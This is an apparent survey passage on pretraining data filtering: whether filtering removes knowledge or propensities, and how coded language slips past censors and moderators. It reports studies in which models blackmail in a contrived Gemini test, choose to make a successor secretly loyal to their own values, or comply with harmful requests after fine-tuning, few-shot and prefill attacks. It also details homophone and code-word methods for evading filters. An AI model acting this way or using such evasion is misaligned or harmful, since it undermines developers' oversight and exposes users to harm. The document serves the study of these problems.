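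Fine-tuning experiments give some idea of how much text it takes to offset filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of an educational web corpus and trained models on the rest. They then measured how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed about 130,000 tokens. The largest, with about a billion parameters, needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, compared with about 20 billion in its pretraining.

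This result overstates what a model would learn from text that a filter missed. The model saw the tokens all at once, in plain medical English, at whatever learning rate worked fastest. Some of the gain may also come from learning how medical papers are written rather than from learning medicine. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuned models still scored below the unfiltered model on biology questions after training on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers. That is about 3,000 times as much text as the medical training used, so the claim that models learn from "little text" is almost meaningless unless it specifies what they learn.

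Glarou and Jaggi argue that a model can still learn an unwanted subject despite sophisticated data selection, because any filter only estimates which documents will teach it. They propose regularly interrupting pretraining to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At a billion parameters, this raised the number of PubMed tokens needed from about 100,000 to 2.1 million. The damage also spread to medical text they had not used this way, which is promising for text that a filter misses. But they can only use documents the filter has recognised, and they didn't test whether the effect extends to the same subject in disguised words.

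In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, warned that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable, and he worried that his own paper had been too optimistic. In 2025 he had thought that a model that only looks things up would be little help to an attacker who could search for the same material. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up his own research, even though he already knew how to code. His warning is about attackers who fine-tune an open-weight model or put the missing information in the prompt, not about coded language.

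### Why a protocol is hard to disguise

The best immediate reply is that some knowledge is very hard to write in code. A laboratory protocol depends on exact names and quantities. The *Deep Ignorance* list includes many ordinary supplies as well as viruses, and a random sample of 100 terms from it contains a brand of DNA extraction kit, a standard liquid for growing cells, two common enzymes and several cell lines. To get past the word search, a writer would have to disguise all but one of the listed terms in a document. Readers would then need a key to the code, and anyone who misread one item could ruin the experiment.

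People also have little reason to write in code when most of the relevant biology is openly published. The coded share of such material may therefore be close to zero, and overall recall would then stay close to 98% however badly the filter handles codes. Nobody seems to have measured the share, but given this reply, it is up to the sceptics to show that people actually write hazardous protocols in code.

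The reply is weaker when the dangerous part is short. A dealer can tell buyers where to meet and what to bring without using technical terms, and an experienced chemist can tell another which step of a published method to skip.

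## The view that the answer depends on the kind of hazard

Much of the coded text online is probably hatred, encouragement of self-harm or pornography, all of which can be written without the exact terms that a laboratory method requires. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering can remove precise knowledge but can't reliably remove a propensity.

They reason that models acquire knowledge and propensities from different sources. A model can usually state the melting point of an obscure compound only if it has read the figure, and few documents contain it. If a filter deletes those documents, the model has to guess. Rudeness has no such narrow source, because a model can form an insult from common words. O'Brien and colleagues count toxicity, attempts to comply with harmful requests, and adherence to a set of principles as propensities. A model can have the propensity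 to comply without the knowledge to be useful, as when it is asked how to pick a lock and gives instructions that would never open one.

If they are right, it matters little when a filter misses coded hatred, because catching it would not have made the model polite. Missing coded facts matters much more, because removing them would have kept the model from learning them. *Position* (2026) also argues that developers should treat limiting what a model can do as a separate goal from aligning it with human values.

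### Training only on safe text

The hypothesis grew out of two experiments in which removing harmful text seemed to backfire. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, after which both the standard and the safety-pretrained models refused nearly all such requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

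After the maths training, the model pretrained on unfiltered pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model pretrained only on pages that scored 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the second model complied more often because it had never seen unsafe text and so had not learned how to respond to it.

They got better results by rewriting harmful pages. One page showed a postcard of a lynching, and a language model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding rewritten pages of this kind lowered compliance from 43.8% to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request brought it down to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it down to 20.0%. "Safety is not about censorship," they conclude. The drop in compliance is good evidence that explanations help, but the five-point rise is much weaker evidence that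 filtering does harm.

Some of the same researchers later compared models that received the extra material from the beginning of training, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). The model that never received it, and so saw only safe pages, was the least safe of the four when tested straight after pretraining with the usual way of generating text. Starting after 20% or 60% often worked best. But the comparison included no model trained on untreated web text, so it shows only that filtering alone is worse than filtering plus explanation.

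O'Brien and colleagues then attacked two of Maini's finished models, one filtered and one not. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also tried few-shot attacks, using prompts that contain examples of an assistant complying. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was much more vulnerable to the few-shot prompts, whereas circuit breaking did work as a defense.

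The biology models, by contrast, resisted fine-tuning far longer than models protected by any rival method. But they were also four times as large, and the researchers used a different filter and tested what the models knew, whereas they tested Maini's models with requests the models should refuse. A cleaner experiment, which nobody seems to have run, would filter a body of facts and a propensity out of the same corpus, then attack both resulting models in the same way.

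### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further than Maini by adding abusive text to the training data. They trained a series of models, each with about a billion parameters, on C4, the filtered web corpus, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%. Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and toxic statements, with the toxic ones aimed at 13 demographic groups. An automated scorer rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

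Without intervention, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the C4-only model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4. The order reversed when the researchers steered the models by finding the pattern of internal activity associated with toxicity and pushing each model away from it as it wrote. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.3 and the C4-only model 36.3, and neither got much worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering lowered the scores to 2.6 and 19.8 but hurt general prediction, especially in the 4chan model. The benefit shrank above 10% 4chan text.

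Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

This equals 0 when the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in training were more entangled than the rest, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples. A model that has seen little abuse may therefore store "toxic" very close to a harmless feature, in which case steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs the harmless feature.

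The case for keeping toxic text depends on who controls the finished model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without steering, and it is then more toxic than a model trained without that text. Methods that change the weights gave mixed results. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model scored 38.9 without 4chan text and 27.5 with 10% of it. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the scores were nearly the same, at 39.3 and 37.6.

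*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further pretraining could make a model less toxic when nobody prompted it, but that some prompts still drew out toxic text. O'Brien's hypothesis that a model needs few or no toxic examples to produce toxic text would explain both this result and the C4-only model's starting score of 41.4. But C4's filter relied on simple rules, such as a list of swear words, which let through hatred in polite or coded language, and the C4-only model may have learned from that. Maini's filter was better, since it combined two classifiers and used whichever gave the higher harm score, but it too may have missed some. Until someone measures how much disguised abuse these filters missed, the experiments can't fully show whether the toxicity remained because filtering doesn't remove propensities or because these filters didn't remove the abuse.

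### Refusing questions after filtering

A model may need to have seen abuse to avoid it, but Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions without having learned medicine. The researchers trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everything else normally, then tested them on new questions.

Models trained with the placeholder refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Models that could still read the medical tokens as context refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did not learn to separate medical requests from ordinary ones well, and refused both almost equally often. Developers who copy *Deep Ignorance* and delete whole documents might therefore get a model that is ignorant of the hazard and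 also hard to train to refuse questions about it.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If it has never trained on medical terms, it can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. This doesn't work for abuse, because the model has already seen the words in most insults in harmless sentences. The explanation fits O'Brien's distinction well, though Rathi and Radford tested it only indirectly.

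It also suggests that filtered models would be bad at refusing coded questions. "Geordie cough" consists of two familiar words, so a tendency to refuse unfamiliar medical vocabulary wouldn't apply to it. This might not matter much for pure knowledge, because a model can't reveal an answer it doesn't know. It matters more for a propensity, because a model can join in with a coded insult without having learned any particular fact.

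### What models read about AI

Developers also worry about propensities unrelated to abuse, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown. Training data includes many descriptions of AI systems that do these things, from fiction and safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues, including Kyle O'Brien, tested whether this material makes models behave worse. They used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline.

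They wrote 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offer it two actions, one aligned with its developers' wishes and one not. A typical question asks the AI to design its own successor, and the misaligned choice is to make the successor secretly loyal to the AI's own values. They then trained further models of 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, they used a word list to remove the 9.3% of pretraining documents flagged as discussing AI or sinister intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. For another, they kept the whole corpus and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face such situations and behave well. Another model was trained with both changes.

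The table gives the share of misaligned choices on questions drawn from articles about AI safety. The models in the last column had also gone through the usual later training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | After pretraining and mid-training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 9% |
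| Filtered, with good examples added | 4% | 7% |

Filtering affected propensities, since it reduced misaligned choices. But good examples reduced them much more, from 45% to 9%, while filtering alone had reduced them by only six percentage points by the end of training. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with both treatments made misaligned choices slightly more often than the one with good examples alone (15.6% against 13.2%).

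Coded language is unlikely to explain why filtering did less, because people who write about AI have little reason to disguise the subject. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. The added documents often showed an AI considering and rejecting the bad option, much as Maini's moral lessons explained why something was wrong.

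The result has limits. The unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect confusion, since choosing at random between two actions would give 50%. The researchers also wrote the good examples around the same scenarios as the article questions. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions with no matching documents. Stories about kind and loyal AI companions were much less effective than documents about the specific dilemmas. All the answers were single choices in hypothetical situations, which may be weak evidence of what a model would do over a long task.

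Adding documents about badly behaved AIs at first raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%. After later training, though, the model given these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, 21% against 34%, which resembles Li's result with 4chan. When the researchers added the documents only during mid-training, the final rate was 42%, so adding such text does not reliably reduce misaligned choices.

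*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that engineering the pretraining data can protect against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. This is compatible with O'Brien's hypothesis if engineering the data includes adding text. The document also proposes that developers share filters for child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols, since no developer benefits from having either in its training data. A developer has good reasons to delete abuse material whether or not this changes how the model behaves.

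### When dropping the examples changes nothing

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a harder case in supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from example conversations. This stage uses much less text than pretraining, but the evidence is still relevant to propensities. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of the safety-related traits of its Gemini models come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from stages such as reinforcement learning.

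In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* described two such traits. Gemini sometimes denied that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits appeared when the team trained a version of Gemini on 10,000 prompts with answers written by another Gemini model, but they largely didn't appear when the answers came from other companies' models.

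Next the team looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's eliminated the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts and answers hardly changed it. The team saw the same pattern with blackmail and 540 prompts that led to role-play.

Google DeepMind lists seven possible explanations for why the trait survives filtering and doesn't settle on one. One is that milder examples of the trait, which are hard to detect, remain in the data and are enough to teach it. Another is that the model infers from all the other answers what sort of assistant it is supposed to be, and adopts the rest of that character's traits. If the milder examples are the cause, a better filter might help, and coded abuse could have the same effect in pretraining by preserving a propensity after the open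 abuse is removed. If the model is inferring a whole character, a better filter would not help much. In both cases, replacing the bad examples with good ones worked, but deleting them did not.

### Facts and habits in the same forum

Self-harm and illegal trade can fall on both sides of the distinction, because a forum may mix facts about methods or suppliers with encouragement, in-jokes and advice about whom to trust. Even where the hazard is purely factual, a filter may be unable to remove it without also removing information people need.

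*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in an artificial world of invented relations between drugs and their effects, some good and some dangerous. A text may say that drug B leads to heart failure, which a patient needs to know, or it may start from heart failure and name drug B as a way to cause it, which a poisoner would want to know. The researchers counted only this reversed form as harmful, removed it from the training text, and trained a small model of 135 million parameters to refuse requests for it.

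The model could still work out the answers from the permitted text. It gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when an attacker supplied the first word of its reply, and to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting the harmful texts as warnings did worse than deleting them, with harmful answers to 43.0% and 62.0% of requests in the same two tests. That goes against Maini's result, perhaps because the model can still learn which drug it is from a warning that names it. Maini's rewritten pages were mostly meant to change an attitude.

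This world is far simpler than the real one, but it is a reasonable model of self-harm, where coded language is a relatively small part of the problem. Medicine leaflets and poison-control pages list dangerous overdoses in plain words, and a developer would not want to delete them. A filter that caught every coded post on a self-harm forum would therefore leave most of those facts in the corpus. The forum mostly adds encouragement and secrecy, which are closer to a propensity than to knowledge, and the experiments suggest that deleting the posts would do less than showing the model how to respond to someone in distress.

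Illegal trade is different because much of what a buyer wants to know doesn't appear in leaflets. The buyer needs precise facts, such as which site to use, how sellers check new customers and what a price list means, and probably only a few documents contain them. By O'Brien's reasoning, filtering should remove this kind of knowledge. But the people who write those documents also have the strongest reason to use code. The hypothesis assumes that the filter can find the text, which was reasonable for virology papers but is a poor assumption here. A good filter for coded text would therefore be more useful against illegal trade than against hatred, even though people disguise both.

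The code itself is also knowledge. A model that has never read that "fish" can mean a weak card player can't help a moderator understand a poker invitation that uses the word. Li, Chen and colleagues found that their models got steadily better at recognising toxic statements as they read more of 4chan. Removing all the coded text might leave a model with fewer dangerous facts but also make it worse at spotting new coded posts.

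It would also be hard to train such a model to respond differently to different people. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A model trained on no text about the drug trade might likewise refuse both a buyer asking for a supplier and a nurse asking what her patient meant.

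## How well coded language gets past censors and moderators

Social media companies were trying to catch disguised text long before AI developers were, and researchers have tested how often it gets past them. Much of the evidence comes from China, where platforms must enforce government rules on what people may post, and users have for many years disguised their posts to evade those rules.

### How a Chinese platform removes a post

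In *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, the political scientists King, Pan and Roberts (2014) describe setting up their own site to learn how platforms censor. They rented server space, installed a popular forum program and asked the suppliers' support staff how to keep the site within the rules. The program let them hold posts for review by keyword, user, internet address or time of day. The staff recommended hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting government censors.

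In 2013 the three researchers wrote 1,200 posts by hand and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites. Software on 66 of the sites held at least some posts for a person to check. This delayed 40% of the posts, and 63% of the delayed ones never appeared. Censors could also delete a post after publication, usually within a day. Overall, they removed posts about protests and similar events 20 to 40 percentage points more often than posts about other news. Whether a post praised or attacked the government made almost no difference.

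The software was much worse than the human censors at finding these posts. Writing about a protest made a post only slightly more likely to trigger a review. The software also held slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it, because both sides use the same keywords. King and colleagues conclude that keyword matching did little to advance the government's aims and that human censors corrected its mistakes.

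In *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2012) followed about 3,500 Weibo users who often wrote on sensitive topics, checking each account once a minute. Weibo refused some posts, held others for a manual check while telling the author that a server was synchronising data, and made others visible only to their author. After finding a banned post, it could also delete the reposts, most of which disappeared within minutes of each other, or search older posts for a keyword.

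One such search seems to have caught a coded word. 天朝 (*tiān cháo*, "Celestial Empire") is a mocking name for modern China, and some users made it ruder by replacing the first character with 兲, which combines the two characters of a word for "bastard". Among the users that Zhu and colleagues followed, Weibo usually deleted zero to six posts a day with this spelling, but it deleted 14 on 22 August 2012. Weibo also deleted posts that had a hyphen or slash in the middle of 启东 (Qidong), a city where residents were protesting against a waste project, so breaking up a banned word did not reliably protect a post. Of the original posts that Weibo deleted, it removed a quarter between 5 and 30 minutes after publication and nearly 90% within a day.

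### River crabs

Each Chinese character normally stands for one syllable, and many share the same one. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) counted 12,166 characters in a sample of Weibo posts but only 419 syllables, ignoring tone (the pitch pattern that helps distinguish words). With an average of about 29 characters per syllable, a writer avoiding one character can usually choose from many others that sound the same.

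The best-known example began with a slogan. In the 2000s the Chinese government promoted a "harmonious society", and internet users joked that censors had "harmonised" any post that vanished. "Harmonious" became slang for censorship, and users who wanted to complain about it wrote "river crab" instead:

| | First character | Second character | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the writer means | 和 (*hé*, "harmony") | 谐 (*xié*, "in tune") | 和谐, "harmonious" |
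| What the writer types | 河 (*hé*, "river") | 蟹 (*xiè*, "crab") | 河蟹, "river crab" |

Chinese internet users who complain about deleted posts sometimes write 河蟹 (*héxiè*, "river crab") in place of 和谐 (*héxié*, "harmony"), a euphemism for censorship. The two words sound the same except for the tone of the second syllable, which rises in *xié* and falls in *xiè*. A computer stores each character as a separate number, so a search for 和谐 doesn't find 河蟹. Someone who reads the sentence aloud hears almost the right word, and since a crab makes no sense in a complaint about deleted posts, they look for another meaning. A platform can add 河蟹 to its blocklist, but that also blocks ordinary posts about eating crab.

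### Homophones chosen at random

Censors know "river crab" too, so Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues wrote a program that picks a different homophone each time. For each character in a banned word, the program lists the characters with the same syllable and scores them by how common they are. It adds up the scores for every possible combination, then chooses at random from the 20 highest. 政府 (*zhèngfǔ*, "government") might become two common characters that mean nothing together. Common characters score higher because readers know them, and because their combinations are more likely to appear by chance in harmless posts, which a censor would also block by banning the combination. The program also shortens long banned words, because a string of four or five characters is so rare that a censor could ban it and block few harmless posts.

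To test the program, the researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored. They used new accounts to post each one in its original form and again with homophones in place of the banned words, then checked the posts every minute for 48 hours.

| | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Posts published | 552 | 576 |
| Published posts removed individually | 31 | 177 |
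| Published posts gone after 48 hours, for any reason | 226 | 239 |
| Average life of individually removed posts | 1.3 hours | 3.9 hours |

Using homophones gave a Weibo post a slightly better chance of publication and probably a few more hours online. Coded posts lasted three times as long as the originals on average, but the averages cover only posts that Weibo removed individually, and just 31 of those had the original wording. They leave out another 195 original posts and 62 coded ones that disappeared because Weibo shut down the account. After two days, about the same share of each was still online, 54% of the original posts and 55% of the coded ones.

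Oddly, more than half of these previously censored posts survived even in plain words. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors were lenient because the new accounts had no followers and much of the news was old. Weibo removed a larger share of the more recent posts, in both the plain and coded versions. The results might have been quite different for a popular author writing about a current topic.

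The researchers also paid 22 native speakers to read the coded posts, with three people reading each one. They reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings, and most readers found the post clear for 605 of the 608 posts. But they guessed every original word correctly in only 30% of readings, so people can evidently follow a post without decoding all of it. The readers knew that homophones had replaced some words, and they judged their own understanding, so the clarity figures are probably too high. On the other hand, many were reading about events from years earlier with no thread or pictures to help them.

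The main problem for censors would be false alarms. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that the homophones of an average banned word would match about 47,000 harmless posts a day. A censor who reads 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to check them. Checking the matches for all 422 banned words in the study would take about 830 people working eight-hour days. That is a large staff, but an industry that already employed more than 50,000 censors could probably have supplied it. The estimate also assumes that a person has to read every match, but a program that considered the rest of the post might dismiss most of them.

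### Codes built on meaning

People also invent codes that no list of homophones would contain. Ji and Knight (2018) collected many of them in *Creative Language Encoding under Censorship*, a position paper on how software might learn to write in code. They cite an earlier analysis in which 26% of coded names drew on a person's reputation and 21% on some characteristic. Users called the politician Zhou Yongkang "Master Kang", after a brand of instant noodles that shares a Chinese character with his name. They called Bo Xilai, who ran the city of Chongqing until his downfall, "Conquer West King", after a historical figure who governed the same region and also ended his career under arrest.

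Some writers code a whole story. One post from the time of Bo's arrest said that Beijing was hosting a tug-of-war for the elderly with nine contestants, and that the Master Kang team was losing. The nine contestants stood for the members of the Communist Party's Standing Committee. Someone replied that Tomato had retreated and asked what flavour Master Kang still had. The Chinese word for "tomato" sounds like "western red city", meaning Chongqing. The reply also makes sense as a remark about noodles. Every word in the exchange is harmless, so a platform would have to block "tomato", "noodles" or "tug-of-war" to catch it.

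As Ji and Knight point out, writers usually can't agree on a codebook with their readers in advance. So the post itself has to contain enough clues, and the reader has to know enough about the events to use them. For example, a mention of nine elderly contestants would help almost no one except readers who follow Chinese politics.

Ji and Knight did not test whether such posts last longer than plain ones. Weibo users surveyed by Chen and colleagues rated satire, acronyms and homophones the most effective ways past the censors. Most had some experience of censorship, since 79% said Weibo had censored them. But the survey measured only opinion, and a user whose joke stays online can't tell whether the plain version would have stayed online too. In the homophone experiment, where researchers posted both versions, the coded posts did no better after two days. Satire might do better than homophones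 because human censors can miss it as well, but nobody seems to have tested this in the same way.

A platform can also decide to accept false alarms. According to Ji and Knight, after a rainstorm killed 77 people in Beijing in July 2012, censors blocked the ordinary word for "accident", which removed posts about every kind of accident. Using a common word as code therefore protects a post only while the censor wants to keep the harmless posts that use the same word.

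### A banned interview in 22 formats

In March 2020 the Chinese magazine *People* published an interview with Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital. She said that she had warned colleagues about a SARS-like virus in late December and that her hospital had reprimanded her for it. Censors quickly deleted the interview, and users spent the following days reposting it.

They translated it into at least five languages and reformatted it in at least 22 ways, according to the Taipei Times (2020). There were versions in Morse code, braille and oracle bone script, the earliest form of Chinese writing, and on song sheets. Freedom House's *Coronavirus cover-ups, disinformation, netizen pushback* (2020) reproduces an opening paragraph that mixes emoji with Chinese characters. Some people wrote the text backwards, and one version was in Sindarin, an elvish language J.R.R.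 Tolkien invented for his novels.

Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Evade Social Media Censors to Repost Doctor's Banned Virus Essay* reports that some copies of the doctor's interview lasted only minutes while others were still visible hours later, and that the distortions made some versions hard to decipher. Very few readers in China can have learned about the virus from the version in Sindarin, one of Tolkien's invented languages. South China Morning Post's *Censored coronavirus news shows up again as emoji* says the trend became at least as much about defying the censors as about sharing the interview.

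The case is poor evidence that a code can teach someone something new, though people who think codes always win often cite it. By the time the strangest versions appeared, many readers already knew what the interview said or could find a plain copy. A program can also quickly decode several of the formats, such as backwards text and Morse code, once someone recognises them. A censor who saw a long post in Morse code that week could delete it without reading it. The formats worked because keyword searches weren't set up to detect them and because people posted new copies faster than censors removed the old ones.

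### What users think the censors remove

People decide what to write in code by guessing what censors want to remove, and they often guess wrong. Many assume that censors target criticism of the government, but in 2013 King and colleagues found that on almost every topic they tested, critical posts were no more likely to be removed than supportive ones. Censorship has tightened since, but censors at the time would probably have left up some of the complaints about officials that people disguised.

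For *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020) collected about 41,000 Weibo posts from late 2018 that contained sensitive search terms, such as names and phrases connected with human rights or the Cultural Revolution. Weibo removed only 952 of them (about 2.3%). The sample leaves out posts that Weibo blocked before publication and posts with words too sensitive for users to search for, so the full rate of censorship was higher. But a sensitive word alone was not enough to get most published posts deleted.

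They then showed 800 of the posts, half of them censored, to 37 people and asked which ones Weibo would censor. The participants correctly identified 23.8% of the censored posts and 83.6% of the others. On an even mix, that is about 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. An earlier experiment on posts about Bo Xilai had a similar result. Ng, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistic Characteristics of Censorable Language on SinaWeibo*, report an average accuracy of 63.5%, but 125 of the 200 posts were censored, so answering "censored" every time would have scored 62.5%.

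If users can't tell which posts are at risk of removal, they will disguise some harmless posts and write some forbidden ones in plain words. The amount of coded language on a platform is therefore a poor measure of how much forbidden material it contains. A coded post that stays up is also weak evidence that the code worked, because Weibo might not have removed the plain version either.

### Algospeak outside China

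On TikTok and similar platforms, people have to guess how an algorithm will treat their words. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe algospeak as wording meant to be opaque to machines but clear to a broad human audience. Much of the early evidence comes from an interview study by Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug, who collected 70 examples from content creators in 2023. They also studied how creators' awareness of the algorithm affects their use of algospeak.

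*Stronger Together* (2025) gives the examples "seggs" for "sex", "Opposite of Love" for "hate", and "Leon Skum" to avoid naming Elon Musk. Interviews are a good way to find out which words creators avoid and why, but they can't show whether TikTok would have penalised the plain word, because creators rarely post the same video with each wording. A creator whose video gets few views may blame a word in the caption when viewers weren't interested.

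In 2016 users of 4chan organised a campaign called "Operation Google", in which they replaced ethnic slurs with the names of technology companies. Google was developing software to detect abuse, and the joke was that the company would have to block its own name. Like "river crab", the code used words too common to ban. But the campaign was public, so anyone, including Google's engineers, could learn the vocabulary. *Stronger Together* also discusses dog whistles, remarks that signal support to one group without provoking another. These are harder to identify because the plain reading may also be true, and the speaker can always insist on it.

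Researchers can observe moderation much more directly on Roblox, a gaming platform with about 144 million daily users, many of them children. Roblox checks chat messages before they appear and replaces forbidden parts with hash signs, so anyone in the game can see that it has removed something. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded 336 hours of video showing public chat in four popular games and used software to extract about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked parts of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

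A language model flagged 7,254 of 38,856 segments of Roblox conversation as possibly unsafe. The model made mistakes, and the researchers checked its choices only until they stopped finding new types of problem, so this figure doesn't measure how often moderation failed. They still found many messages, including grooming and harassment, that Roblox should have caught. Its filter handled explicit words on their own but often missed meaning that built up over several messages.

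Kaushik and colleagues then read 12,612 messages by 94 users whose chat Roblox had already masked. These users reworded their messages and tried again. They used code words and odd spellings, split sentences over several lines, and sent test messages to find out what the filter would block. This is good evidence that people adapt to a filter they can see working. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because the study selected only users who had been caught before, and 94 people are a tiny share of all users.

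Some communities have partly replaced disguised words with pictures and sounds. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who promote eating disorders through images and audio whose meaning insiders recognise, while the accompanying text may reveal nothing. When it reveals nothing, a text filter would miss the video, but a language model trained only on the caption wouldn't learn the hidden meaning either.

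### Heavier codes reach fewer readers

A writer could defeat any filter by replacing every word, but then nobody would understand the post. Fillies and colleagues express this as a choice of how heavily to code a message. Let d be the amount of coding, U(d) the share of the audience that still understands the message, and D(d) the chance that a moderator's software detects it. The writer wants the value of d that makes

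U(d) × (1 − D(d))

as large as possible. Both U and D fall as d rises, so more coding protects the message but loses readers. How quickly it loses them depends on how much background the writer and readers share. With invented figures, a message with zero to four code words might do as follows:

| Code words | Escapes detection | Strangers who understand | Strangers reached | Insiders who understand | Insiders reached |
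|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 6% | 90% | 27% |
| 3 | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 80% | 56% |
| 4 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 50% | 45% |

Coded language hardly helps a writer reach strangers, because they stop understanding the message about as quickly as moderation software stops recognizing it. For a group with its own vocabulary, using three code words raises the share of members reached from 5% to 56%, but adding a fourth lowers it.

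Fillies and colleagues tested whether this holds for real text. They wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised one to five words in each, using seven methods that ranged from misspelling to arbitrary code words. This produced 700 messages. They then asked seven language models to judge whether each message contained misinformation and, in a separate task, to work out the original words.

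Misspellings and sound-alikes such as "Kovit" for "Covid" were easy to read but gave little protection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still flagged more than 80% of the sentences with five altered spellings. Code words hid the meaning much better. For most of the models, two or three code words were enough to get half the sentences past the detector. But about one code word was enough to stop the models from recovering the original in half the cases, so a reader who didn't know the code would usually stop understanding the message before it had enough code words to evade detection.

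The readers in this experiment were language models, mostly older or smaller ones, and their answers counted as correct only if they reproduced the original word almost exactly. Human readers may do better, since those in the Weibo experiment understood nearly every post even though they recovered all the banned words less than a third of the time. The code words were also new, whereas someone who has used a forum for a year already knows its usual ones. So the limit on evasion is strict for propaganda and advertising, which are meant to reach as many strangers as possible, and much looser for a closed group.

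Subject matter also limits what coded language can convey. Readers of the tug-of-war story could fill in the gaps because they already knew roughly what had happened, but a reader trying to learn an unfamiliar technique has much less background knowledge to draw on.

### A live censor and a training filter

All these writers were trying to get past a moderator who might delete a post within minutes. A pretraining filter works on text collected months or years earlier, and several of the tricks that work on a platform lose their value there. Splitting a sentence over five chat messages defeats software that checks one message at a time, but if the whole conversation ends up in one training document, a classifier can check the pieces together. A few extra hours online matter a great deal to someone spreading news of a protest, but they affect a training corpus only if a web crawler visits the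 page during that time.

Roblox users can also learn from failed attempts, because hash signs immediately show them what the filter caught. People who post on a forum can't adjust their wording this way, because they don't find out whether an AI developer later removed their posts from its training data.

However, a platform's censors can read doubtful posts, look at an author's history and close the account, which most developers can't do. A pretraining filter usually has only the text, so it is most like the automatic stage of Chinese censorship, which King and colleagues found to be the weak part of the system. But a developer can copy one of the censors' cruder methods by excluding an entire forum known for dangerous material. This works whatever code the members use, if the developer knows about the forum and can do without everything else on it.

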